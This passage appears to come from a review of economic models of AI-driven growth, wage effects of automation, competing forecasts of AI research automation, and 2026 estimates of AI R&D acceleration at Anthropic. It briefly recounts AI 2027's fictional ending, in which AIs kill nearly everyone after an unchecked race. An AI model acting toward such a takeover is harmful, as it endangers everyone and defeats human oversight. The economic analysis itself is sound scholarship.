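An intelligence explosion might also leave the rest of the economy largely unchanged. Aghion and colleagues consider a machine that improves itself at mental tasks while production still depends on physical ones. They note that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War without speeding up economic growth. Power plants have improved much less, and the laws of thermodynamics limit further gains. Unless a superintelligence found ways around such limits, production would grow only as fast as the part that is hardest to improve. They also compare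 better researchers to better fishermen. AI "would not change what is in the pond", so a superintelligence might run out of discoveries to make.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, searched American economic data for signs of an explosion. In his model, the outcome depends on how easily computers and software can replace labour, energy and materials. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, better computers eventually stop making much difference to growth. If it is above 1, they account for a growing share of production, and growth accelerates.

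In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth takes off after about 70 years. Wages also rise rapidly, even though almost all income goes to capital. Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model* points out that the rate of innovation is constant in this model, so self-improving machines don't cause the explosion.

Nordhaus applied six tests:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed |
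|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | Unclear, since it was close to 1 |
| Faster productivity growth | No, growth had slowed since the 1950s |
| Rising capital share of income | Yes, by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | No |
| Rising share of information technology in the capital stock | Yes, but slowly |
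| Unmeasured gains from computers showing up in other industries | No |

Nordhaus defined the singularity as economic growth above 20% a year. Extrapolating from the two positive results, he estimated that it was about a century or more away. He published the final version in 2021, and Trammell and Korinek report that updating the analysis to 2025 does not change its conclusions.

These are good tests for an explosion in which computers gradually take over production, but much weaker tests for one that starts in AI research, because that kind of explosion might barely affect national statistics until it was well under way.

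Nordhaus also thought that computers able to do everything people do, as Simon forecast, would probably accelerate productivity much more than Simon expected.

### Machines that reproduce and machines that improve

Trammell and Korinek distinguish two abilities that Good treats as one in his argument. Machines that can do all the work of production can reproduce by building more machines, while machines that can do research can improve their own design.

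Machines that reproduce themselves can raise output and shrink labour's share of it without any new inventions. Suppose a hundred people and a hundred machines each produce one unit a day, and the machines also double their number every year. After ten years there are 102,400 machines, output has risen from 200 units a day to 102,500, and labour's share has fallen from half to about a tenth of one percent. Each person in this example still earns one unit a day.

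Limited land slows this process but does not remove the effect. Less than 5% of income goes to natural resources today, and nearly all the rest could eventually go to machines. Trammell and Korinek calculate that with a resource share of 5%, automating production would raise long-run growth more than tenfold. If technology improved by 1% a year, growth would rise from about 1.5% to 20%.

They find that in nearly every model, machines that can build more machines greatly raise growth and push labour's share of income towards zero. The main exception is an economy where people are still needed to make consumer goods. The effect of automating research alone is less certain, for the reasons given above, and workers would probably keep a substantial share of income because production would still need them. But automating research could speed up the invention of machines that do everything else,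 and automating both production and research makes an explosion much more likely.

Growth does not explode in Restrepo's fully automated economy, because the supply of computing power grows at a fixed rate. If ideas get harder to find at the rate Bloom's estimate implies and computing power grows by 30% a year, output grows by about 40%. Restrepo leaves out the feedback loop in Trammell and Korinek's models, where a richer economy builds more machines, which make it richer still. An explosion therefore depends as much on whether the economy can turn extra income into extra chips quickly enough as on whether machines can do research.

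Full automation could also arrive without rapid progress in AI. Trammell and Korinek argue that if someone can build machines that do all human work at some cost, rising wages will eventually make those machines worth buying.

### Why wages can rise or fall

In the example of the hundred machines, wages stay the same because people and machines are perfect substitutes and nothing else is scarce. Small changes to those assumptions can raise or lower wages.

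Trammell gives an example in which machines can do everything but people still complement them slightly. Output is (√M + √L)², where M is the number of machines and L the number of workers. With one of each, output is 4 and the wage is 2. With 10,000 machines and one worker, output is 10,201 and the wage is 101. The wage rises about fiftyfold, while labour's share of output falls from 50% to 1%.

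Shared land has the opposite effect, because each extra machine leaves less land for everybody else. If people and machines are perfect substitutes and land receives 5% of income, a hundredfold increase in their combined number lowers the wage by about 21%. Halving the wage would take roughly a millionfold increase. These figures assume that technology stays fixed, and a general improvement in technology could offset the fall.

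A shift of investment from workers' tools to robots can also lower wages. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, some firms use only robots and others use workers with equipment. If equipment accounts for a third of output at the firms with workers, wages rise only if the technology that helps workers improves more than half as fast as the robots do. Otherwise, investors move money from equipment to robots faster than the better technology can make up for the loss.

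Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018), in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, examine how long wages might take to recover from automation. In their models, robots replace people but also make buildings and ordinary machinery more valuable, so investors build more of those too. In the main version, wages fall at first and later recover as this other capital accumulates, but the recovery "can easily take generations". Most workers in the model have no savings, so they gain nothing from the robots in the meantime. Berg and colleagues criticise Nordhaus for lumping ordinary capital together with labour, which they think explains why wages rise so strongly in his model.

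### Wages on the way to full automation

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, follow wages as machines master increasingly complex tasks. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means here AI that can perform every task people can. As in Aghion and colleagues' main model, tasks are poor substitutes for each other. The following figures come from their formulas, for an economy with ten units of capital per worker and an elasticity of substitution of 0.2:

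| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first, automation raises wages because people can concentrate on fewer tasks while machines do the rest. Later, too many people compete for the remaining tasks. The wage falls by 85% between the last rows of the table and reaches its lowest level while 9% of tasks still need a person. Those tasks no longer occupy everyone, so some people have to do tasks that machines can also do, and in a competitive market the wage for that work sets the wage for everyone.

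More capital delays the collapse in wages. With a hundred units of capital per worker, wages do not reach their lowest level until machines can do 99% of tasks. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, calls this a race between automation and capital accumulation, which workers can lose even if machines never become able to do every task.

Restrepo instead asks what holds automation back. If computing power is scarce, firms automate a task only when it becomes worth the computing it uses. If computing power is plentiful, they automate it as soon as somebody finds the right algorithm. The two papers give six paths:

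| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh, business as usual | A constant fraction of remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise steadily with output |
| Korinek and Suh, baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Korinek and Suh, aggressive AGI | All tasks within five years | Collapse sooner |
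| Korinek and Suh, bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then recover once capital catches up |
| Restrepo, scarce computing power | Gradual, as computing becomes cheaper | Total wages rise smoothly, though particular groups lose for a time |
| Restrepo, scarce algorithms | Sudden, task by task | Jump up or down, with a drop when a group loses its last task |

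Restrepo argues that total wages cannot end up lower than they were before AI. If they did, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce as they used to, and earn more. The argument fails if the zone also needs land or energy that the rest of the economy has made expensive, although workers' wages and the income from land would together still be higher than before.

Restrepo's model is closer to the one in which wages collapse than his more optimistic conclusion suggests, because he compares the final wage with that of an economy with no computing power at all. In the table of calculated wages, the final wage of 1.0 is also what workers earned before any automation. Workers can therefore lose most of their pay and still earn no less than workers did before automation. His guarantee also covers only total wages, so some groups could end up below their old wages.

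The early rise in wages is more robust than the later collapse, whose size is uncertain. Trammell objects that Korinek and Suh's low final wage depends on an arbitrary choice of how to write their formula. Several versions fit today's economy equally well but imply different wages after full automation. Korinek accepted the point, and his later review with Trammell repeats it.

Like Hanson's model, these models leave out unemployment, which would follow if wages collapsed below the legal minimum or below what people will accept. Economists looking for unemployment before such a collapse might find little, because wages in the calculated example are still near their peak when machines can do 83% of tasks.

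### Objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output rising by 30% or more in a year. One of their arguments that it could happen does not depend on new inventions. They estimate that enough computing power to match a human brain costs about $15,000 per machine worker. If software were as efficient as the brain, an economy that invested 20% of its output could add machine workers fast enough to grow by 30% a year. But if matching a brain takes ten times as much computing power, as some estimates suggest, the economy would have to invest everything it produced to grow that fast.

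They then examine nine objections. They think regulation could delay explosive growth but is unlikely to prevent it, because governments would need to cooperate worldwide for decades while giving up enormous gains. England banned exports of its textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers took it abroad anyway.

A better objection is that automation might happen slowly. If output rises ten-thousandfold over 80 years, growth averages about 12% a year. To average 30% a year, the same rise would have to take only about 35 years. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that the transition could take much longer than 30 to 40 years. They also expect growth to be fastest near the end, because automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks.

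People might also have to supervise machines they cannot trust. If a quarter of tasks still needed people and the elasticity of substitution were one-third, the bottleneck formula implies that output could rise at most eightfold. Erdil and Besiroglu consider those values pessimistic but admit that unreliable AI makes them more plausible.

Erdil and Besiroglu rate most of the objections they examine as unlikely to block explosive growth. Even so, if six objections were independent and each had a 15% chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be 62%. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the objections overlap, which makes the combined risk smaller. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, which seems reasonable given how much depends on quantities nobody has measured in a widely automated economy.

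### Land, energy and human service

The models also differ in what they assume about natural resources and about customers who want a person to serve them:

| Model | Land and energy | Demand for human service |
|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues | Not in the main model, but physical limits could stop an explosion | No special preference; people earn money from tasks machines can't do |
| Nordhaus | Grouped with labour; expects each unit of output to need less of them | No special preference |
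| Trammell and Korinek | A small drag on growth, with resources receiving about 5% of income | May last in childcare, sport, art and religion |
| Korinek and Suh | Not in the main model; in an extension, fixed resources cause stagnation and lower wages | Society could reserve jobs such as priest and judge for people, which might keep wages rising |
| Restrepo | Expects AI to help expand the supply | More computing power can make up for the missing human touch |
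| Erdil and Besiroglu | Room for about 100 times more built-up land and 1,000 times more energy use | Doubt that a preference for human-made goods would block explosive growth |

Resource limits seem unlikely to prevent very fast growth, but they could make it brief. At 30% a year, output grows a hundredfold in under 18 years. By then, construction would cover all the habitable land on Earth unless each unit of output needed less land. Nordhaus expects such savings, and notes that the energy needed for a computation has fallen about ten-trillionfold since the first electronic computers. Efficiency in farming and housing has not improved nearly as much.

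Customers' preference for human service matters more for wages than for growth. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better machine doctor because it lacked a human touch. Most probably wouldn't, because they care more about the result of the treatment than about who provides it. But a sports fan may care mainly that the athletes are human. If customers insist on a person however capable machines become, the cost of computing no longer caps that person's pay. Trammell and Korinek note that even spending on horses has not approached zero since cars replaced them, though far fewer horses now work.

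## Whether AI research or ordinary work is automated first, 2024–2026

In growth models, automating research affects wages differently from automating production, but economists usually have to assume which comes first. From 2024, as language models began to write useful software, forecasters argued about the order. Some expected AI companies to automate their own research while most jobs changed little. Others expected automation to spread through ordinary work and cause much of the acceleration. Sceptics doubted that either would happen quickly.

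### Aschenbrenner's remote worker

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on AI and national security. In one of them, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he predicted that AI would become a "drop-in remote worker" by about 2027. A company would give it the same files, messages and software as a new employee, then leave it to work on a project for weeks. It could do almost any job that people can do remotely, including AI research.

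Aschenbrenner thought the economic effect might be sudden, because firms take a long time to redesign their work around weaker models and the drop-in worker might arrive before they finish. The value they get from AI would then jump. Employment figures would change little before the jump, because firms would have replaced few people with the weaker models.

An intelligence explosion would not require firms to adopt AI first. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner describes an AI researcher's job as reading papers, thinking of experiments, running them on a computer and interpreting the results. None of this requires a robot, so AI research could be automated while people are still "getting haircuts normally". In his more cautious timetable, AI speeds up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026–27, by more than three times in 2027–28, when it can do over 90% of a researcher's job, and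 by ten times or more in 2028–29.

The essays imply that remote jobs are at risk from about 2027, although regulation could protect lawyers and doctors for longer. Manual jobs would follow once automated researchers had worked out how to control robots, which Aschenbrenner thought might take a few more years. He also thought families might keep hiring human nannies. The essays do not forecast unemployment year by year.

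He expected AI companies to have enough chips to do the work of 100 million researchers, compared with a few hundred people at a leading company. Yet he predicted only a tenfold speed-up, mainly because experiments also need chips. His friend James Bradbury thought even that might be too high. Universities had tens of thousands of machine learning researchers, but about a thousand people inside AI companies produced most of the progress on leading models. Bradbury attributed this to the academics' lack of computing power. If so, adding millions of automated researchers might not help much either.

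Aschenbrenner replied that many academics had been working on other kinds of AI and did not know what the companies had learned. Automated researchers, he argued, would have that knowledge and could check every experiment thoroughly before running it. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding mistakes and choosing experiments better could save most projects between two-thirds and nine-tenths of their computing. If they are right, a tenfold speed-up is plausible for a while. But a company can eliminate this waste only once, and further gains require more chips or algorithms that reduce the computing each experiment uses.

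### Jobs in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors, is a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. The authors measure research speed by how many weeks people alone would need to make one week's progress on algorithms. Employment changes as follows:

| Date in the story | Research speed | What happens to jobs |
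|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 1.5 to 2 | AI takes some jobs and creates others; junior programmers struggle, while people who can manage teams of AIs earn a great deal |
| March to May 2027 | 4 | Little more happens, because OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself |
| July 2027 | More than 10 | OpenBrain sells a cheap model, and firms almost stop hiring programmers |
| August 2027 | 25 | The government offers job training and unemployment insurance |
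| October 2027 | 50 | A newspaper reveals that an unreleased model could automate most white-collar jobs |
| 2028 | Not given | OpenBrain releases a superintelligence; people lose their jobs, and many go to build robot factories for very high pay |
| 2029 | Not given | Almost everyone is obsolete and lives on a generous basic income |

The last two rows come from the ending in which OpenBrain keeps racing a Chinese rival and AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030. AI 2027 also has an ending in which the company slows down. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, though their median forecasts were later, and they have since revised their dates in both directions.

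In the story, AI research is already going ten times faster by the time the public can buy a model good enough to threaten most office jobs, because OpenBrain uses its best models for research. Shulman suggested in 2008 that the first maker of brain emulations would do the same. OpenBrain releases the cheap model only when its rivals start to catch up.

In the scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain's researchers keep their jobs for a while after AI surpasses them at programming. In March 2027, the company's AI systems do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working 30 times as fast, but research speeds up only fourfold because programming is no longer the bottleneck. In June, removing the remaining people would still halve the pace of research, because they are better than the AI at choosing which experiments to run. They work in shifts around the clock and know that their labour will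 matter for only a few more months.

A company that withholds its best model also gives up revenue that could help pay for chips. In the story, OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026 by selling other models, but its computing costs $40 billion. Investors could cover that gap for a year or two if they expected the company to build a superintelligence. If they lost patience, the company would have to sell its best models sooner, which would put jobs outside AI research at risk earlier in the intelligence explosion.

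### Software, technology and industry

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, describes how an intelligence explosion might spread from software to the rest of technology and then to industry. Wages would probably respond differently at each stage.

In the software stage, AI systems find better algorithms for existing chips, and the improved systems find still better ones. A separate report, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, warns that this could happen faster than society can adapt because nobody has to manufacture anything. The process could also fizzle out. The first successful office photocopier, released in 1959, saved its designers some trips to the library, but this did not make photocopiers improve at an ever faster rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse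 think there is a roughly even chance that software progress would accelerate. Wages outside AI companies need not change at this stage if those companies use the new systems mainly for research.

In the technology stage, machines do research in other sciences too. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate what it would take to fit a century of technological progress into ten years. They assume that speed rises with research effort to the power of 0.75. Ten times the speed then requires about 21.5 times the effort. Since ideas also get harder to find, effort has to keep growing by 40% a year to maintain that speed:

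21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

Research effort would therefore have to grow about 620-fold over the decade. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, it grows fivefold each year once machines match human researchers, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

One objection is that this calculation counts thinking but leaves out laboratory work. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be slower in fields such as drug development, where experiments take a long time, and faster in mathematics and computer science. Their general reply is that machines could supply far more thinking than the calculation requires. The extra thinking would help where scientists can replace experiments with simulations or choose better experiments, but it would not shorten a two-year drug trial.

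Machines able to do research across the sciences could probably also do most other office work. The cost of computing would then start to cap the pay of scientists, lawyers and accountants. Technicians and builders might earn more, because the machines would need people to run experiments and build laboratories.

In the industrial stage, robots build factories that make more robots. *AI 2027* describes this stage in the most detail and basically agrees with Forethought's account. In its scenario, a superintelligence in 2028 uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to tell displaced office workers how to build each factory. Their pay soars because manual labor now limits how fast factories can be built. By the end of the year, the factories are producing a million robots a month and using most of their new capacity to build more, and the robot economy could double in about a year.

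If robot production started at 12 million a year and doubled annually, the factories would make 180 million robots in four years, more than the number of people with jobs in the United States. If each robot could replace one worker, the boom in manual wages would last only a few years.

The authors support the doubling time with the example of car plants, which need less than a year to turn out cars weighing about as much as the plant itself. But these plants produce only cars, while a robot economy would also have to reproduce its machine tools, chip plants, mines and power stations, some of which take years to build. The authors reply that governments could convert existing factories, as they did in the Second World War, and that superintelligences would manage the work much better. Conversion could make the start very fast, but the robot economy would still need new mines and power stations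 once it had outgrown the old economy.

### Automating ordinary work first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who both worked at the research group Epoch AI, expect most of AI's value to come from ordinary work. They argued in a 2025 essay, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, that people overestimate how much economic growth comes from research. Much of that growth comes from giving workers more and better equipment, and machines that can do ordinary jobs would add both workers and equipment. This would start the feedback loop in Erdil and Besiroglu's growth model, in which a larger economy builds more machine workers.

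They also doubt that machines could automate research long before other jobs. A researcher has to plan for months, work with colleagues, notice when something has gone wrong and sometimes handle equipment. A machine that could do all this could also do most office work. By then, simpler machines would already have transformed much of the economy.

AI companies have a financial reason to automate ordinary work, since very few people are AI researchers. Transformer's *Think people hate AI now?* mentions a report that Anthropic planned to tell Wall Street its potential market was worth more than $30 trillion, based on all the paid work its models could take over. Erdil and Besiroglu left Epoch AI to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, they explained why they thought human-level AI was still about three decades away.

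In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel described a supply chain of firms that build practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argued that this training would be pointless if AI companies were close to a machine that could learn on the job as people do. The practice suggests that ordinary work may be automated one skill at a time rather than all at once by a machine that can do everything.

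However, AI companies can train a machine specifically for AI research, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, without first building one that can do every job. They can then use the research machine to find better ways of learning everything else.

Erdil answers that even an excellent automated researcher needs chips for experiments. If software progress depends on a growing supply of chips, it also depends on factories to make them, power stations to run them, and customers to pay for them. This argument fails if automated researchers can keep finding better algorithms with the chips they already have, and nobody has settled whether they can.

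### Wages below subsistence

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes people who expect automated research to bring overwhelming power or human extinction from those who hold a "replacement doctrine". On the replacement view, machines take over many or nearly all human tasks, but people still take part in the economy, if only as owners and consumers. Erdil and Barnett share much of this view, although they expect the economy to grow explosively.

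Wages in such an economy could fall below subsistence, the amount a person needs to stay alive, even if nobody lost control of the machines. In a January 2025 essay, Barnett put the chance of this at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century. He reasoned that companies could add machine workers much faster than the land, buildings and equipment that make workers productive, so each worker, human or machine, would have less to work with.

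How far wages fall depends on how many other inputs to production stay scarce. Suppose people and machines are perfect substitutes, technology stays the same, and land and equipment together earn 35% of income. If the supply of both land and equipment were fixed, wages would fall by 90% once there were about 700 times as many workers, counting machines. Wages would fall far less if only land were fixed. A fall below subsistence within 20 years is therefore most plausible if factories and equipment grow much more slowly than the number of machine workers, or if machines become very cheap compared with food and housing.

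The best objection is that better technology could raise wages faster than crowding lowered them. Machine workers would presumably invent things too, including cheaper ways to grow food. Barnett accepted that this might happen for a time but doubted that it could last indefinitely, since land and energy are finite. His one-in-three estimate is reasonable as a warning, but it depends on how fast several quantities change relative to one another, which nobody can yet forecast well. Even if wages did fall, Bostrom argued, people who owned capital need not be poor.

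### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect the whole process to be much slower. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from their adoption, each of which has its own delays. Electricity, for example, took decades to make factories much more productive. Replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor helped little, and the larger gains came only after owners rearranged their factories around many small motors.

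Many Americans had tried generative AI by 2024, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals. They think that over decades, as machines take over more tasks, people will spend more of their time telling AI systems what to do and checking the results, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to operating machines.

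Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker is the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor. A firm has to rebuild its factory to use electric motors well, but it could use a machine that joins video calls and reads the company's files without rebuilding anything. They would reply that a machine that does well in tests may still fail at the job, because much of what it needs to know can only be learned by doing the work. Somebody also has to take responsibility for its mistakes, and cleverer machines do not speed up medical trials or court cases much.

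This reply is convincing for hospitals and courts, but much less so for AI research. An AI company builds, uses and evaluates its own systems, without needing approval from an outside customer or licensing board. Most of the economy could therefore adopt AI as slowly as it adopted electricity while AI companies quickly automated their own research. Slow adoption would protect jobs for a time without preventing an intelligence explosion.

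Narayanan and Kapoor later narrowed the disagreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 joint statement with several *AI 2027* authors. They all agreed that AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if somebody built and deployed it soon, but they still disagreed about how likely that was. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

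### Layoffs before or after the jump

These views lead to different expectations about what people would see:

| View | When most layoffs come | Other signs | Time between widespread layoffs and full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research first | After AI research has sped up sharply | Companies hold back their best models and use more of their chips for research | Months to a few years |
| Ordinary work first | Before or during a more gradual acceleration | AI revenue, chip production and economic growth rise together | Perhaps a decade or more |
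| Normal technology | Gradually, with no general jump | People spend more of their working time supervising AI | Many decades, if full automation comes at all |

Layoffs among programmers would not show which is automated first, because programming is both an ordinary job and part of AI research. In *AI 2027*, junior programmers struggle well before the intelligence explosion. Layoffs across accounting, sales and administration would be better evidence for Erdil and Barnett's view, especially if AI research were speeding up only slowly. If research sped up sharply while employers kept hiring for those jobs, the order Aschenbrenner expects would look more likely.

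AI research and ordinary work could also be automated at the same time. Euronews (2026) describes a scenario in which AI agents write all computer code and handle research projects lasting weeks by 2027. Displaced office workers move into lower-paid jobs and manual trades, which pushes down wages there too. In this scenario, the United States enters a recession by mid-2027, and unemployment passes 10% by 2028. It would be impossible to tell from the unemployment rate alone whether an intelligence explosion was also under way, without information from inside AI companies.

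The order matters greatly for policy. In *AI 2027*, hiring of programmers nearly stops in July and superintelligence arrives only five months later, in December. A government that waited for unemployment to rise before designing new income support would probably still be debating it when the explosion ended. If human-level AI is about three decades away, as Erdil and Besiroglu argued in 2025, governments have far longer to change taxes, pensions and the ownership of capital. In the future Narayanan and Kapoor expect, ordinary unemployment insurance and retraining could provide much of the support workers need.

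A government could prepare without knowing which view is right by passing a law now that starts payments automatically if employment or labour's share of income falls below a set level. The law would cost almost nothing if neither fell that far, and the payments would not depend on a legislature acting within five months.

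## Measuring whether AI speeds up its own improvement, 2025–2026

AI companies kept their research records private, so outsiders had little evidence about which work machines would take over first. Some figures came out in 2026. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests leading AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI was the main reason. Seven weeks earlier, Cunningham and colleagues had calculated that AI's help with research was still too weak to keep progress accelerating by itself. Both estimates can be right, because progress can speed up and then settle at the faster pace.

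### From better algorithms to better models and back

Cunningham and colleagues start with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a company needs less computing power to train a model to a given standard. By one simple measure, the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years. Higher efficiency makes a company's next models more capable, and more capable models help its researchers find further savings. This is the core loop, and its strength is the product of three elasticities:

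- The return to research, λ/(1 − φ) in the growth models, is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%.
- The response of research to capability measures how much a better model adds to research effort.
- The response of capability to efficiency measures how much better the models become when efficiency rises.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

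Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many tests into one score. They estimate that efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return to research is about 1. Scores rise by about 6.5 points when the computing used for training grows 2.7-fold, or about 4.5 points when it doubles, and they assume that an equal gain in efficiency has the same effect. The condition is then:

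1 × (gain in research effort per point) × 6.5 > 1

The gain in research productivity has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%, per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are one point apart, so switching to the newer model would have to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's first coding agent. They assume the older model did not speed up research at all. In a spring 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4.

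At 9%, a one-point improvement raises research effort enough to produce about another 0.56 points. That gain produces another 0.32, then 0.18, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. At 15%, each point would produce another full point, and the total would grow without limit. These two cases correspond to Yudkowsky's distinction between a fizzle and a chain reaction.

Even a feedback loop that dies out can speed up progress considerably. Companies keep hiring people and buying chips, which would improve their models even without AI's help. If the loop turns each point gained this way into 2.3 points, progress settles at 2.3 times its former pace. A doubling of Anthropic's speed is therefore about what the 9% figure implies in the long run. But in the model, progress takes years to reach that pace, so a doubling within one year suggests that the loop has become stronger or that something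 else helped.

### How firm the 15% and the 9% are

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ widely, and the threshold moves with them. The following figures use the same formula. The last row assumes faster growth in research effort for illustration:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (Cunningham and colleagues' choice) | 3-fold | 15% |
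| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 18% |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 23% |

The tenfold figure is a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, and it would put the observed 9% above the threshold. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. If that means total research effort is growing faster than threefold, the threshold is higher than 15%. Nobody outside the companies can confidently say which row is right.

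The 9% gain per point is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give 2–4% per point. Human labour is also only one input to research. If experiments matter as much as labour, quadrupling what researchers can do only doubles research output, and the gain per point falls to about 4%.

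The latest models may add much more than the average, though. Suppose productivity rose from 1 to 1.5 over the first ten points and from 1.5 to 4 over the last six. The average gain would still be 9% per point, but the recent gain would be about 18%, enough for acceleration to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, so their calculation is better evidence about 2025 than about 2027.

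They also suggest estimating the gain without asking staff, by multiplying the share of research spending that goes on running AI models by an exponent for how much a model's quality counts compared with the number of copies. Older data put the exponent between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach the 15% threshold, a company would then have to spend half its research budget on running AI if the exponent is 0.3, and all of it if the exponent is 0.15. The companies have published almost nothing about this share.

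Other researchers have tried to measure the rest of the loop. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's report on a software intelligence explosion, studied the returns to software research. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the historical estimates as showing that existing algorithms do not make new ones easy enough to find for progress to accelerate by itself. To accelerate, progress needs another source of feedback, such as AI systems that do the research.

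Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who also worked on the September paper, asked whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop. They looked at how AI companies changed their mix of researchers and experimental computing when the relative price of the two changed. If companies readily replace one with the other, machine researchers can make up for scarce chips. The results were inconclusive, so the effect of adding researchers could vary widely. With a hundred times as many researchers and no extra chips, research effort would rise tenfold if the two inputs were equally important and moderately easy to substitute. If every experiment needed a fixed amount of computing, it might not rise at all. In 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments, so a shortage of chips for experiments could matter a lot.

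Better algorithms may also need bigger computers. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency has improved faster for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the available training compute limits how much better algorithms can help. A company whose AI researchers invented a much better algorithm would then have to wait for more chips before it could benefit. The calibration leaves out the revenue from better models, which could pay for more chips. Including it would make acceleration easier to sustain.

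### Code, surveys and research decisions

Anthropic published its own evidence in *When AI builds itself* (2026), an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. The amount of code per engineer at the company stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2024.

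Favaro and Clark warn that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. A model can also use more lines than a person would for the same program. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones, researchers must be getting more than twice as much done. All the economic models Kwa tried gave that result, but some colleagues disagreed with the assumptions.

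In the essay's other measurement, which is closer to what a researcher does, Favaro and Clark compared the decisions that people and Claude made at choice points in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 made the better decision about half the time. Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, did so 64% of the time. This is a modest lead on individual decisions, and a research project depends on a long series of them.

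Test results in AI companies' own reports are also uneven. Models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to make a program more efficient, but they often fail at complicated debugging.

Staff surveys are the weakest of these sources. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. Responding to the fourfold figure in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, asked what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it. In a METR experiment published in 2025, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Later models do seem to help, but METR (2026) found that its randomised trials could no longer reliably measure how much.

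### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment avoids some of these problems by measuring how fast the models improve instead of how productive people feel. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal records of test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

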